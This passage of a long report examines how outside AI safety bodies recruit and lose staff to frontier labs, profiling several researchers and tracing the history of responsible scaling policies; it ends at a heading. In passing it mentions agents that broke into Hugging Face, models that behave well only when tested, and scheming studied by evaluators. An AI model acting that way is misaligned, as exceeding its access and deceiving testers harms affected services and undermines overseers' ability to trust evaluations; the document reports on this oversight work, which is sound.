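According to the interviews, people can learn one kind of safety work only at a frontier lab. Engineers who build safeguards into a commercial model have to make it safer without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Labs usually give these jobs to engineers they already employ. Outside bodies don't build commercial models, so they need only enough of this knowledge to judge whether a lab has done the work properly.

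Access to models is a separate problem from experience at a lab. Kidd argued that researchers can do excellent interpretability work on open models, because today's open models are about as capable as the best models of a year or so ago. He thought some research on supervising very capable AI did need newer models. An outside researcher with enough access could do some of this work, which would be closed to a former lab employee without access.

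The table divides the main jobs at an outside body on this basis. The division is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has compared the work of otherwise similar teams with and without lab alumni.

| Job | Need for lab experience | Other places to find people |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests and analysing results | Low | Universities, MATS, training on the job |
| Breaking safeguards and testing cyber abilities | Low | Security agencies, security firms, universities |
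| Judging biological or chemical risks | Low | Universities, government laboratories |
| Building software to run tests | Low | Software firms |
| Drafting policy | Low to moderate | Government, think tanks |
| Interpretability and AI control research | Moderate | MATS, universities, nonprofits such as Redwood |
| Reviewing a lab's claims about its own safety | High | Staff who have spent time inside a lab as embedded evaluators |
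| Investigating how a lab trained a model | High | Few |

Policy drafting gets a mixed rating because some rules, such as the Seoul commitments, depend on technical detail. Someone without lab experience could write such a text, and a government could ask a former lab employee to check it.

For the two jobs at the bottom of the table, a team probably needs at least one or two people who have trained large models at a lab, but they needn't be a majority. The others can bring skills in statistics, security or engineering, and can ask naive questions that someone from a lab might skip.

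Outside bodies would also have to keep replacing that knowledge. Some teams at frontier labs told Teichman that AI tools had completely changed how they worked within three years, so someone who left a lab in 2023 may now know little about its daily routine. Embedded placements can help. METR staff who had never worked at a lab could learn a great deal from 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but they need the lab's permission to be there. A former employee already has the knowledge, although a confidentiality agreement may limit its use.

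## Researchers who left outside bodies for Anthropic and OpenAI

Labs also hire people outside bodies have trained. Anthropic, for example, hired Elizabeth Kelly from the US centre and Fabien Roger from Redwood Research. The outside body then has to train a replacement, though it may gain an ally inside a company it wants to influence.

Two groups have explained such moves in unusual detail. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and later joined Anthropic. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked at the UK institute or Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, which fired all three in the autumn of 2026.

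### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and helped run it until July 2023. In April 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* quoted his plan to study which AI abilities could make a global catastrophe more likely, how to spot them early and what protections they would require. In his own announcement, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said he was leaving because he no longer did much grant-making. By early 2025 he was at Anthropic, where his work included the company's responsible scaling policy.

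Holden Karnofsky's move to Anthropic is a poor test of whether labs can win over outsiders, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. His research agenda did not come from Anthropic, since he had already been working on the same questions for about a year when he left Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith, a philosopher with an Oxford doctorate, joined Open Philanthropy full time at the beginning of 2019. He later led its worldview investigations team, which examined the beliefs behind the funder's AI grants, such as how soon very powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. His last day was 31 October 2025, and he started at Anthropic in mid-November. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he works on Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should think and behave.

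Carlsmith recalls that members of the team he left wanted their reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful person who didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff could follow it and tell them where it went wrong. The team was already breaking up by the time he left. Tom Davidson had gone to Forethought, a research nonprofit, and Lukas Finnveden to Redwood Research. Ajeya Cotra later joined METR. Of these four researchers, only Carlsmith chose a lab over another outside body.

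### Carlsmith's argument for joining

In his post about the move, dated 3 November 2025, Carlsmith wrote more about the objections to his decision than about the reasons for it. He thought that working on Claude's constitution might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident. He also wanted to see up close how a lab develops AI, after years of writing about it from a distance.

Carlsmith had some sympathy with the argument that the job might not matter much, because a constitution can only guide a model that follows it and many people who fear a catastrophe expect it to come from models that ignore their instructions. But he thought a model could also cause a disaster while following its instructions, just as King Midas got what he had asked for. He expected a lot of behaviour to fall between obedience and defiance, and thought the content of the instructions might affect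 how well a model followed them. The content could also matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to gain power.

A broader objection is that Anthropic may do more harm than good by speeding up the race to build more powerful AI, and that nobody should strengthen a company that does. Carlsmith tentatively thought Anthropic does more good than harm, because a lab is unusually well placed to study frightening behaviour in new models, set an example for the industry and give governments credible warnings. He felt worse about the world when he imagined it without Anthropic. In a footnote, however, he said he was wary of relying on the company to do these things when they would badly hurt its business. This is a large concession, since a warning or a pause would probably matter most when it would do the most damage to the business.

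He would not have refused the job even if he had thought Anthropic harmful overall. He thinks some people he knows do good work at institutions much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic. So to change his mind, a critic would have to show that his own work did harm or that he could do more good elsewhere.

Some people who worry about AI think the priority should be to slow or stop its development, and that this is easier to pursue from outside the labs because the labs will resist. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important. But he argued that a pause mainly gives time for research into making AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. He also thought that staff inside a lab could promote restraint, for instance by getting the company to support regulation.

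#### Keeping his independence

Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He informally tells the company's communications staff what he plans to write about AI. If the arrangement stopped him from writing what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. These terms are generous for a company employee, but outsiders most need his evidence about his work at Anthropic, which he can't publish without approval.

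He also saw that his new colleagues might change his views without any rule or pressure. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with them, but he wouldn't promise to resist his colleagues' influence, because he might find good reasons to agree with them. It would be hard for outsiders to tell whether he had learned something or simply absorbed the company's outlook. But he published many of his views on AI before he joined, as few people who move to a lab have done, so outsiders can compare his later writing with his earlier work.

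#### Working on something he thinks could end humanity

Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He believes Anthropic could well cause or contribute to such a disaster, and that everyone who works there should face this. He thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk. In his view, the only good excuse for trying is that someone else would build it anyway. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any of these companies to try.

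He did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down while others carried on, or that people who share his fears should refuse to work there. But he thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so.

### The replies

Greg Colbourn replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for turning the job down. He suspected that Carlsmith knew, deep down, that taking it was wrong. Richard Chappell answered that Carlsmith more likely disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the arguments were, and that Colbourn had no real evidence about what Carlsmith privately believed.

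Colbourn argued more convincingly that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the companies, for example as a lobbyist or diplomat seeking an international treaty. Carlsmith had said that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but that he wouldn't explain his thinking on this, so readers could not check the comparison that mattered most to his decision.

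Another commenter, David Reinstein, posted an AI-written critique. The AI tool graded the essay B-minus and said Carlsmith had not looked hard enough at how rationalisation might lead many safety researchers to the same excuse for joining labs they consider dangerous. For outside bodies, this is probably the most serious objection. Every recruit at every lab can argue that someone else would build the technology anyway. Even if each of them is right that refusing would change very little, together they leave the outside bodies short of experienced people. Lab jobs also tend to come with large salaries. A commenter on LessWrong, another forum, said Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year.

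None of this shows that Carlsmith reasoned badly about his own case. He is one of very few people suited to this job, and someone with more ordinary skills would have a weaker argument for joining.

Michael Dickens asked what conditions would make it right for Anthropic to drop out, and Carlsmith did not answer him on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone repeated the question under Carlsmith's post on LessWrong and quoted an interview in which Karnofsky had described when he would pause if he ran an AI company. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask his policy team and people with contacts at other companies whether a pause would persuade governments to regulate or other companies to stop, or whether they would laugh and carry on.

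Karnofsky's answer is sensible, but outside bodies would struggle to hold a lab to it. An evaluator can measure what a model can do but cannot easily check a company's private guess about how its rivals would react. Under Karnofsky's approach, that guess would depend partly on who knew whom.

Other readers pressed Carlsmith on how he would use his position. One wanted him and like-minded colleagues to urge Anthropic's policy team to tell governments what he had told his readers. Another asked why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, when several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had. He replied that he might still sign, but was unsure about one of its conditions, strong public support. Anthropic probably wasn't holding him back, since some of his new colleagues had signed. Readers also argued at length over his decision to accept shares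 in the company.

Tobias Häberli hoped that Carlsmith would help outsiders work out how far to trust Anthropic. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Carlsmith kept writing in public, but about AI minds rather than his employer. He posted two essays and a talk on how human-like a safe AI's motives need to be and how AIs might do philosophy.

### Has Anthropic drained the pool?

Carlsmith also considered the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He thought this was a real problem because it could encourage groupthink, make people less willing to criticise Anthropic, and leave the field too exposed to one company's failings. He admitted he was making the problem worse, but accepted this because he thought he could do this work much better at Anthropic.

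The main evidence for the complaint is a list of 30 experienced safety researchers at Anthropic, which Beth Barnes wrote from memory. She thought there were probably about 30 more who were borderline cases or whom she was unsure of. She put METR's number at around two or three. The list would therefore still support her claim that Anthropic has drawn far more experienced safety researchers than METR, even if it contained many more errors than she expected.

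Barnes's figures are weaker evidence that Anthropic has taken people from outside bodies. Barnes listed only nine of the 30 people as coming from universities or nonprofits, and one of them, Collin Burns, had also worked at OpenAI. The other 21 came from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They include Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic and so were not recruited by it.

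Some of the people who left OpenAI for Anthropic might have joined an evaluator if Anthropic had not existed. Joe Benton's move to METR shows that lab staff sometimes join evaluators. Outside bodies may therefore have lost more potential recruits than existing staff, but there is no way to count the potential recruits.

Another participant in the same discussion thought Anthropic had a massive negative effect on the availability of safety researchers, and that Google DeepMind probably had a moderate one, offset by the many people who prefer to live in London. They gave no figures. A smaller supply for everyone else is a loss to safety only if these researchers would have done more good elsewhere, which is far from obvious for those who need the newest models.

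Anthropic also adds to the supply of researchers, since most of its past fellows did not join its safety staff. But few of them are likely to have the experience that outside bodies most need.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

On 8 October 2026, a week after news of their dismissal broke, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their careers and gave their side of the dispute in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. The letter mentions Korbak's time at Anthropic but not his job at the UK institute. MATS's *Tomek Korbak*, a biography in his own words, includes that job, and in April 2025 his forum profile still described him as a senior research scientist at the institute.

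| Researcher | Before OpenAI | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic; UK institute | Monitoring of models' reasoning; technical contact for METR |
| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI internship in 2019; team leader at the UK institute | Co-leader of the safety cases programme |
| Mikita Balesni | Founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 | Alignment tests; monitoring of models' reasoning |

Two of the three had worked at a frontier lab before joining the British government. Wang had only been an intern, but Korbak had trained Anthropic's models to be more honest, so he was not clearly an outsider when a lab later hired him.

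OpenAI gained people who already knew how to do work it needed. Geoffrey Irving had made safety cases a speciality of the UK institute, and Korbak had worked on them there. At OpenAI, Wang helped to lead a safety case programme. The institute lost two experienced people, which hurts an organisation of its size, but a lab was now using an approach the institute had helped to develop, which the institute might reasonably count as a success. OpenAI still described safety cases as part of its plans in November, after Wang had left.

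Balesni, who moved from Apollo to OpenAI, was one of the first people to notice that AI models had begun to realise when someone was testing them. A lab needs to know whether its models can do this, because a model that behaves well only during tests can fool its developer as easily as an outsider. Balesni could also have told OpenAI how an outside tester thinks, which might help a company prepare for an examination, but there is no evidence that OpenAI used him in this way.

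The three brought their own priorities to OpenAI. Before joining, they had started a position paper with researchers from across the industry on chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving. They warned that this method was fragile, and Korbak and Balesni continued to work on it at OpenAI. Wang says she coined the term "pacing", which was then popularized by Pacing the Frontier, a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. This suggests that new recruits can influence a lab's staff as well as be influenced by them, though it is Wang's own account of her influence.

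### Two accounts of the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations. On 9 October, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI did not say publicly what the information was or who had received it.

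The three gave quite different accounts of what had happened to each of them.

Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact while it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him, in conversation, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. In the letter, the three argued that nobody had handled an investigation like this before and that OpenAI was still working out its policies. They said Korbak had made every effort to follow the rules as they stood.

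Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not. According to the letter, she then clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. He said that board members and senior executives knew he was doing this, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, and pointed out that it had undermined their work.

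Parts of these accounts are compatible. Korbak could have shared something with METR in good faith, under unclear rules, and OpenAI could still have considered it a violation. The three deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, but they don't deny the dealings themselves. OpenAI's policies at the time and the messages themselves would settle this, but neither is public.

Wang's case does not fit the theory that OpenAI was punishing contact with outside bodies, because the reason OpenAI gave her had nothing to do with them. Still, she warned her former colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The stated reason may have been a pretext, or OpenAI may have dealt with three separate problems at once. OpenAI has not discussed the details, which makes it more tempting to suspect a pretext, but employers often have legal reasons not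 to discuss a dismissal.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings showed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he was likely to side with the three who were fired. But his conclusion does not depend on whether they broke a rule, because either way OpenAI alone decided what its staff could tell an investigator.

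### Talking to former colleagues

The evidence that former outsiders keep in touch with their old employers is thin. Korbak's trouble came from his dealings with METR, where he is not known to have worked. Balesni is a better example, because OpenAI carried out several projects with Apollo Research, his former employer. Apollo lists joint work on training models not to scheme and on how models behave when they know someone is watching. While at OpenAI, Korbak also offered to mentor MATS fellows, who might later work at outside bodies.

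These contacts help both sides, because a former evaluator inside a lab knows what an outside investigator will need, and the investigator is more likely to trust their answers. The former evaluator may also be more willing to share information, having once worked on the side that was denied it. An outside body would value this, but the lab might see it as a security risk.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues said they feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, and less than six weeks later it chose both METR and Apollo for its pilot of embedded evaluations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities within the access it has.

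The second fear was better founded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the pilot fell short of what Sam Altman had promised on 12 September. He reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The firings should not be blamed for this, because OpenAI might have offered the same terms if Korbak had still been there. Lawyers and security staff nearly always narrow a chief executive's promise of access when they have to write it down.

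Mowshowitz also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, another evaluator in the pilot, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. A purchase would have turned a whole team of outside researchers into lab employees at once, and the refusal suggests that some outsiders will turn down a very large sum. However, Goodfire's work in the pilot is mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is less of an outside check than METR or Apollo.

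The pilot also has rules for conversations between evaluators and staff. Apollo cannot publish anything that relies on what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the findings. An employee in Korbak's position would now have a clearer idea of how an evaluator can use what he tells it, but the evaluator can no longer publish a fact just because a friend inside the company mentioned it.

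## Responsible scaling policies and the careers of the people who proposed them

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop and promote responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later, as an Anthropic employee, led a major rewrite of the company's own policy. Paul Christiano, Beth Barnes and Chris Painter also contributed to the original idea. The policies are a good test of whether shared careers and friendships shape what outside bodies propose, because all four people have ties to labs, and Christiano and Karnofsky have explained their reasoning at length.

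In a responsible scaling policy, a developer lists the safeguards it would need to safely build or use models with particular dangerous abilities, and tests its models as they improve. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to keep users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it couldn't prevent misuse by users, it would have to stop using the model, even internally. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would have to stop developing models with that ability until its security improved.

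### Who wrote the policies

METR, then called ARC Evals, credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Painter for help with framing and language. Barnes led the project, though the credits don't describe her contribution.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its general explanation. Anthropic wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing outside the lab, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In its announcement, Anthropic also credited ARC Evals with originating the framework.

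Christiano was also one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company's board had to consult before changing its responsible scaling policy.

The idea reached governments quickly. By the end of October, Britain's science secretary, Michelle Donelan, had discussed responsible scaling in a speech. Dario Amodei presented Anthropic's policy at the British government's AI Safety Summit soon afterwards. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish similar safety frameworks. Civil servants and diplomats presumably wrote most of the text of that promise, and Geoffrey Irving checked its technical details.

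| Person | Part in the policies | Frontier labs | Ties to others in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Designed much of the framework | OpenAI | Founded the centre where Barnes started METR; trustee at Anthropic |
| Beth Barnes | Led METR when it published the framework | DeepMind, OpenAI | Worked at Christiano's centre |
| Chris Painter | Helped with framing and language | OpenAI (contract work) | Worked with Barnes at OpenAI and METR |
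| Holden Karnofsky | Helped develop and promote the idea; led Anthropic's third version | Anthropic, full time from January 2025 | Married to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president |
| Dario Amodei | Runs the first lab to adopt a policy | OpenAI, Anthropic | Worked with Christiano and Irving at OpenAI |
| Evan Hubinger | Defended the policies in public | Anthropic | Works at Amodei's company |
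| Geoffrey Irving | Checked the wording in Seoul | Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind | Worked with Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI |

At least five of these seven people had worked at OpenAI, where all five researched debate as a safety method. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in a 2018 paper, and Barnes and Painter worked on it the following year. This is a very small group to have produced a norm that 12 companies had adopted in some form by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

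### Anthropic's third version

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it. In the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It kept its existing safeguards but turned the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

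Williams and Freund, who work at the research nonprofit GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to think that Anthropic was better off being honest than leaving in place a promise it would not keep. They still complained that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

The old promise always had exceptions. In 2023 METR suggested letting a developer carry on if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. The first version of Anthropic's policy had a narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's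 thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

On this point METR had recommended more freedom than Anthropic at first gave itself, although METR also wanted a public admission of danger. METR had already made allowances for the competitive pressure on a cautious lab, which counts against the idea that it drafted a strict rule and Anthropic watered it down.

Many people had nevertheless taken the promise as firm. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's essay on the change, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments he had found clear and consistent. Another commenter disagreed, citing Karnofsky's 2023 writing in favour of conditional pauses.

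### The argument that the network shaped the norm

The network argument applies the idea of cultural capture to the writing of rules. People with former colleagues, friends or a spouse at a lab know which demands the lab would strongly resist, and may come to regard those demands as unrealistic. When such people design a rule, they will look for one a lab could adopt without great harm to its business. The lab would write and adopt such a rule voluntarily, and would have to act only if a future test showed danger.

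Labs find licensing, liability and a halt harder to accept. A government with licensing powers could refuse to let a company build a model, victims could sue under a liability law, and a halt would stop the work altogether. None of these depends on the company's consent. According to the network argument, people close to the labs will tend to overlook such rules or dismiss them as impractical.

The early policies fit this description well, since the company chose the thresholds, ran the tests and decided whether a model had passed. In its announcement, Anthropic reassured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude. METR described the policies as a first step that labs could take by themselves, not as something designed for policymakers.

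In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky writes that in 2023 he assumed companies knew better than he did what was achievable, and would object to anything that wasn't. He now wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but expects burdensome rules with small benefits to provoke a backlash against safety work in general. Governments also weigh costs when they regulate, so an interest in what companies can bear does not prove capture by industry. But someone from outside the industry might have first asked how much risk the public should accept, and then what that limit would cost the companies.

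In 2023, a reader replying to an essay by Christiano wrote that responsible scaling policies "support regulatory capture", because Anthropic had invented its own way of managing risk and governments might enforce it in place of more established methods. Another reader asked Karnofsky that year how far his conflicts of interest explained his preference for these policies over an immediate pause. Karnofsky had disclosed his marriage at the top of his essay, along with a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

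#### Studies of the field's culture

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) supports the claim that such a network exists. Ahmed and colleagues examined online forums, careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community a continuing voice in debates about AI.

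This evidence suggests that support for scaling policies came more from a community than from an employer. Karnofsky, for example, was promoting them more than a year before he joined Anthropic full time.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. But the people who proposed scaling policies faced harsh criticism within that world. The Alignment Forum's *Responsible Scaling Policies* page (2023) lists Hubinger's essay "RSPs are pauses done right" alongside "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

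A 2025 paper by Yew and Judge, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites, has the subtitle *How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*. This charge differs from the network argument, because a company could use a voluntary policy to delay regulation even if people with no ties to the company had designed the policy in good faith.

### What the authors already believed

METR said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, which suggests that friendship had not simply made the authors complacent.

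In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) thought the risk from AI was large enough that a competent government would regulate immediately. He estimated that very good scaling policies might cut the risk tenfold, but added that it was reasonable to object to calling a company "responsible" if it still imposed a 1% risk of extinction. He also wanted effective independent oversight of changes to Anthropic's policy, although he sat on the trust that the board had to consult.

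In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built very powerful systems soon on the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause both AI research and the production of advanced chips. He supported scaling policies as a compromise. People who thought the danger was remote could agree to pause if certain tests showed otherwise, and he hoped this broader agreement would lead to better regulation.

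These statements count against the idea that the authors were lenient with labs because they didn't see the danger, but the timing makes them weaker evidence. METR rewrote the paragraph about regulation on 26 October, a month after first publishing it, because readers worried that it presented the policies as a good substitute for regulation. Christiano's and Karnofsky's essays also date from October, and Karnofsky said people had asked him to be explicit. They may have held these views all along, but at first they focused their public effort on the part of their programme that labs could accept.

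Estimates of the danger don't explain who proposed what, either. Joe Benton reports that Hubinger, his former manager at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Hubinger defended the scaling policies. At about the same time, a campaigner who also put the risk above 10% argued that all progress towards human-level AI should already have stopped, and accused many people in AI safety of saying milder things in public than they believed. Concern about extinction also extends beyond this circle. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe.

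People with similar fears made very different proposals because they disagreed about what was politically possible and how far to trust the companies. Friendships could easily affect both judgements. But a cautious person might prefer compromise without knowing anyone at a lab, and might also be more willing to take a job at one.

### What Karnofsky learned inside Anthropic

The main alternative to the network argument is that people who know labs propose moderate rules because they know what works. Karnofsky offers some good evidence for this. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very similar to its scaling policy. The work required many teams to change products and handle customer complaints and exemption requests, and the policy gave them a shared goal. An outsider could see the finished safeguards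 but would have trouble learning why the company built them.

Karnofsky also describes how the policy could distort Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, at great cost. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. This is uncomfortable for an employee to publish, which makes his account more credible.

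Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high either. METR had warned in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building reliable tests, so people outside the labs could foresee this problem.

The old policy also implied that Anthropic would need security strong enough to stop the best-resourced governments from stealing a model. The think tank RAND had concluded that the highest level of such security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND's conclusion gives some outside support to Anthropic's claim that it could not meet the standard, although RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been another of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

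People can accept these facts and still disagree about what the rule should be. If the necessary safeguards will not be ready in time, a lab might conclude that it should drop the requirement, while someone living next door might conclude that the lab should not build the model. Karnofsky preferred to drop the requirement because he expected other companies to take advantage of any pause. Experience inside a lab helped him see that the safeguards were unattainable, but deciding who should bear the resulting risk takes values as well as expertise.

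In his 2023 essay, written before he joined Anthropic, he stressed how valuable it would be to agree that some conditions would justify a pause. In his 2026 essay, written after he joined, he said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and that he was "affirmatively excited" about a policy that did not promise one. The positions are compatible, because in 2023 he mostly wanted pauses backed by regulation and METR's framework already had its exception. But his emphasis has clearly moved towards what a single company can manage. He could have changed it because of what he learned, because he absorbed his colleagues' outlook, or both.

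### Stricter proposals from current and former lab staff

Several lab staff asked for rules that would bind their own companies before the first scaling policy existed, although the network argument also implies that such requests should be rare. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system of private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), written with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Governments would license the regulators, and companies would have to buy their services. Companies would have some choice of regulator but could not opt out.

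In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for government safety standards and discussed licensing. Its abstract states that self-regulation is unlikely to provide enough protection and that governments will need to intervene. Jade Leung was one of its lead authors while still at OpenAI, so a lab employee was helping to make the case for stronger rules than the ones METR and Anthropic published two months later. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the network argument.

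A year later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "right to warn" letter. They wanted protection from retaliation if they shared concerns about serious risks. They also complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had recently left OpenAI and later founded the AI Futures Project.

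The labs had good reason to dislike this letter, so its signatories were asking for more than their employers found comfortable. But even these critics began by asking the companies for promises, and those promises concerned what employees could say rather than what a company could build. They may have thought companies could act faster than governments, which was also METR's argument for scaling policies.

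Miles Brundage's auditing institute, AVERI, addresses a weakness in the original policies by asking outsiders to check whether companies do what they claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published in the month AVERI launched, proposes rigorous outside assessment of labs' safety and security practices. Benton has also called for independent assessments. Working at a lab seems to have made both men less willing to accept a company's own account of its safety. Audits are stricter than self-assessment, though a lab that passes one can keep building AI.

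The proposals above show that people who have worked at a lab can support strict rules. They aren't evidence of what the typical former employee thinks, because former employees who speak out are unusual, and unhappy ones have more reason to write than contented ones.

#### The July 2026 letter

"Pacing the Frontier" gives a broader view of current staff's opinions. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. A copy of the letter's signatory list by akrolsmir (2026) recorded 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, on 28 July, the day it was published. By early August more than 1,300 people had signed.

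The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Nolan described the letter's wording as careful and slightly vague. Congressman Josh Gottheimer supported the letter and went further, calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*, 2026).

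Employees did not have to defy their employers much to sign the letter. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Mowshowitz reported the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the signatories at launch nevertheless withheld their names. Some may have feared trouble at work or wanted privacy.

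The letter fits the network argument in one respect, since more than a thousand lab employees agreed on a demand that would place no burden on their companies that week. But they were asking for a system that could eventually restrain every lab, including their own, which is a bigger demand than a company policy that its own board can rewrite. The demand also follows from Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause promise, that a company cannot safely stop while its competitors continue. Williams and Freund had written that, by its own logic, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

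### Proposals from people outside the labs

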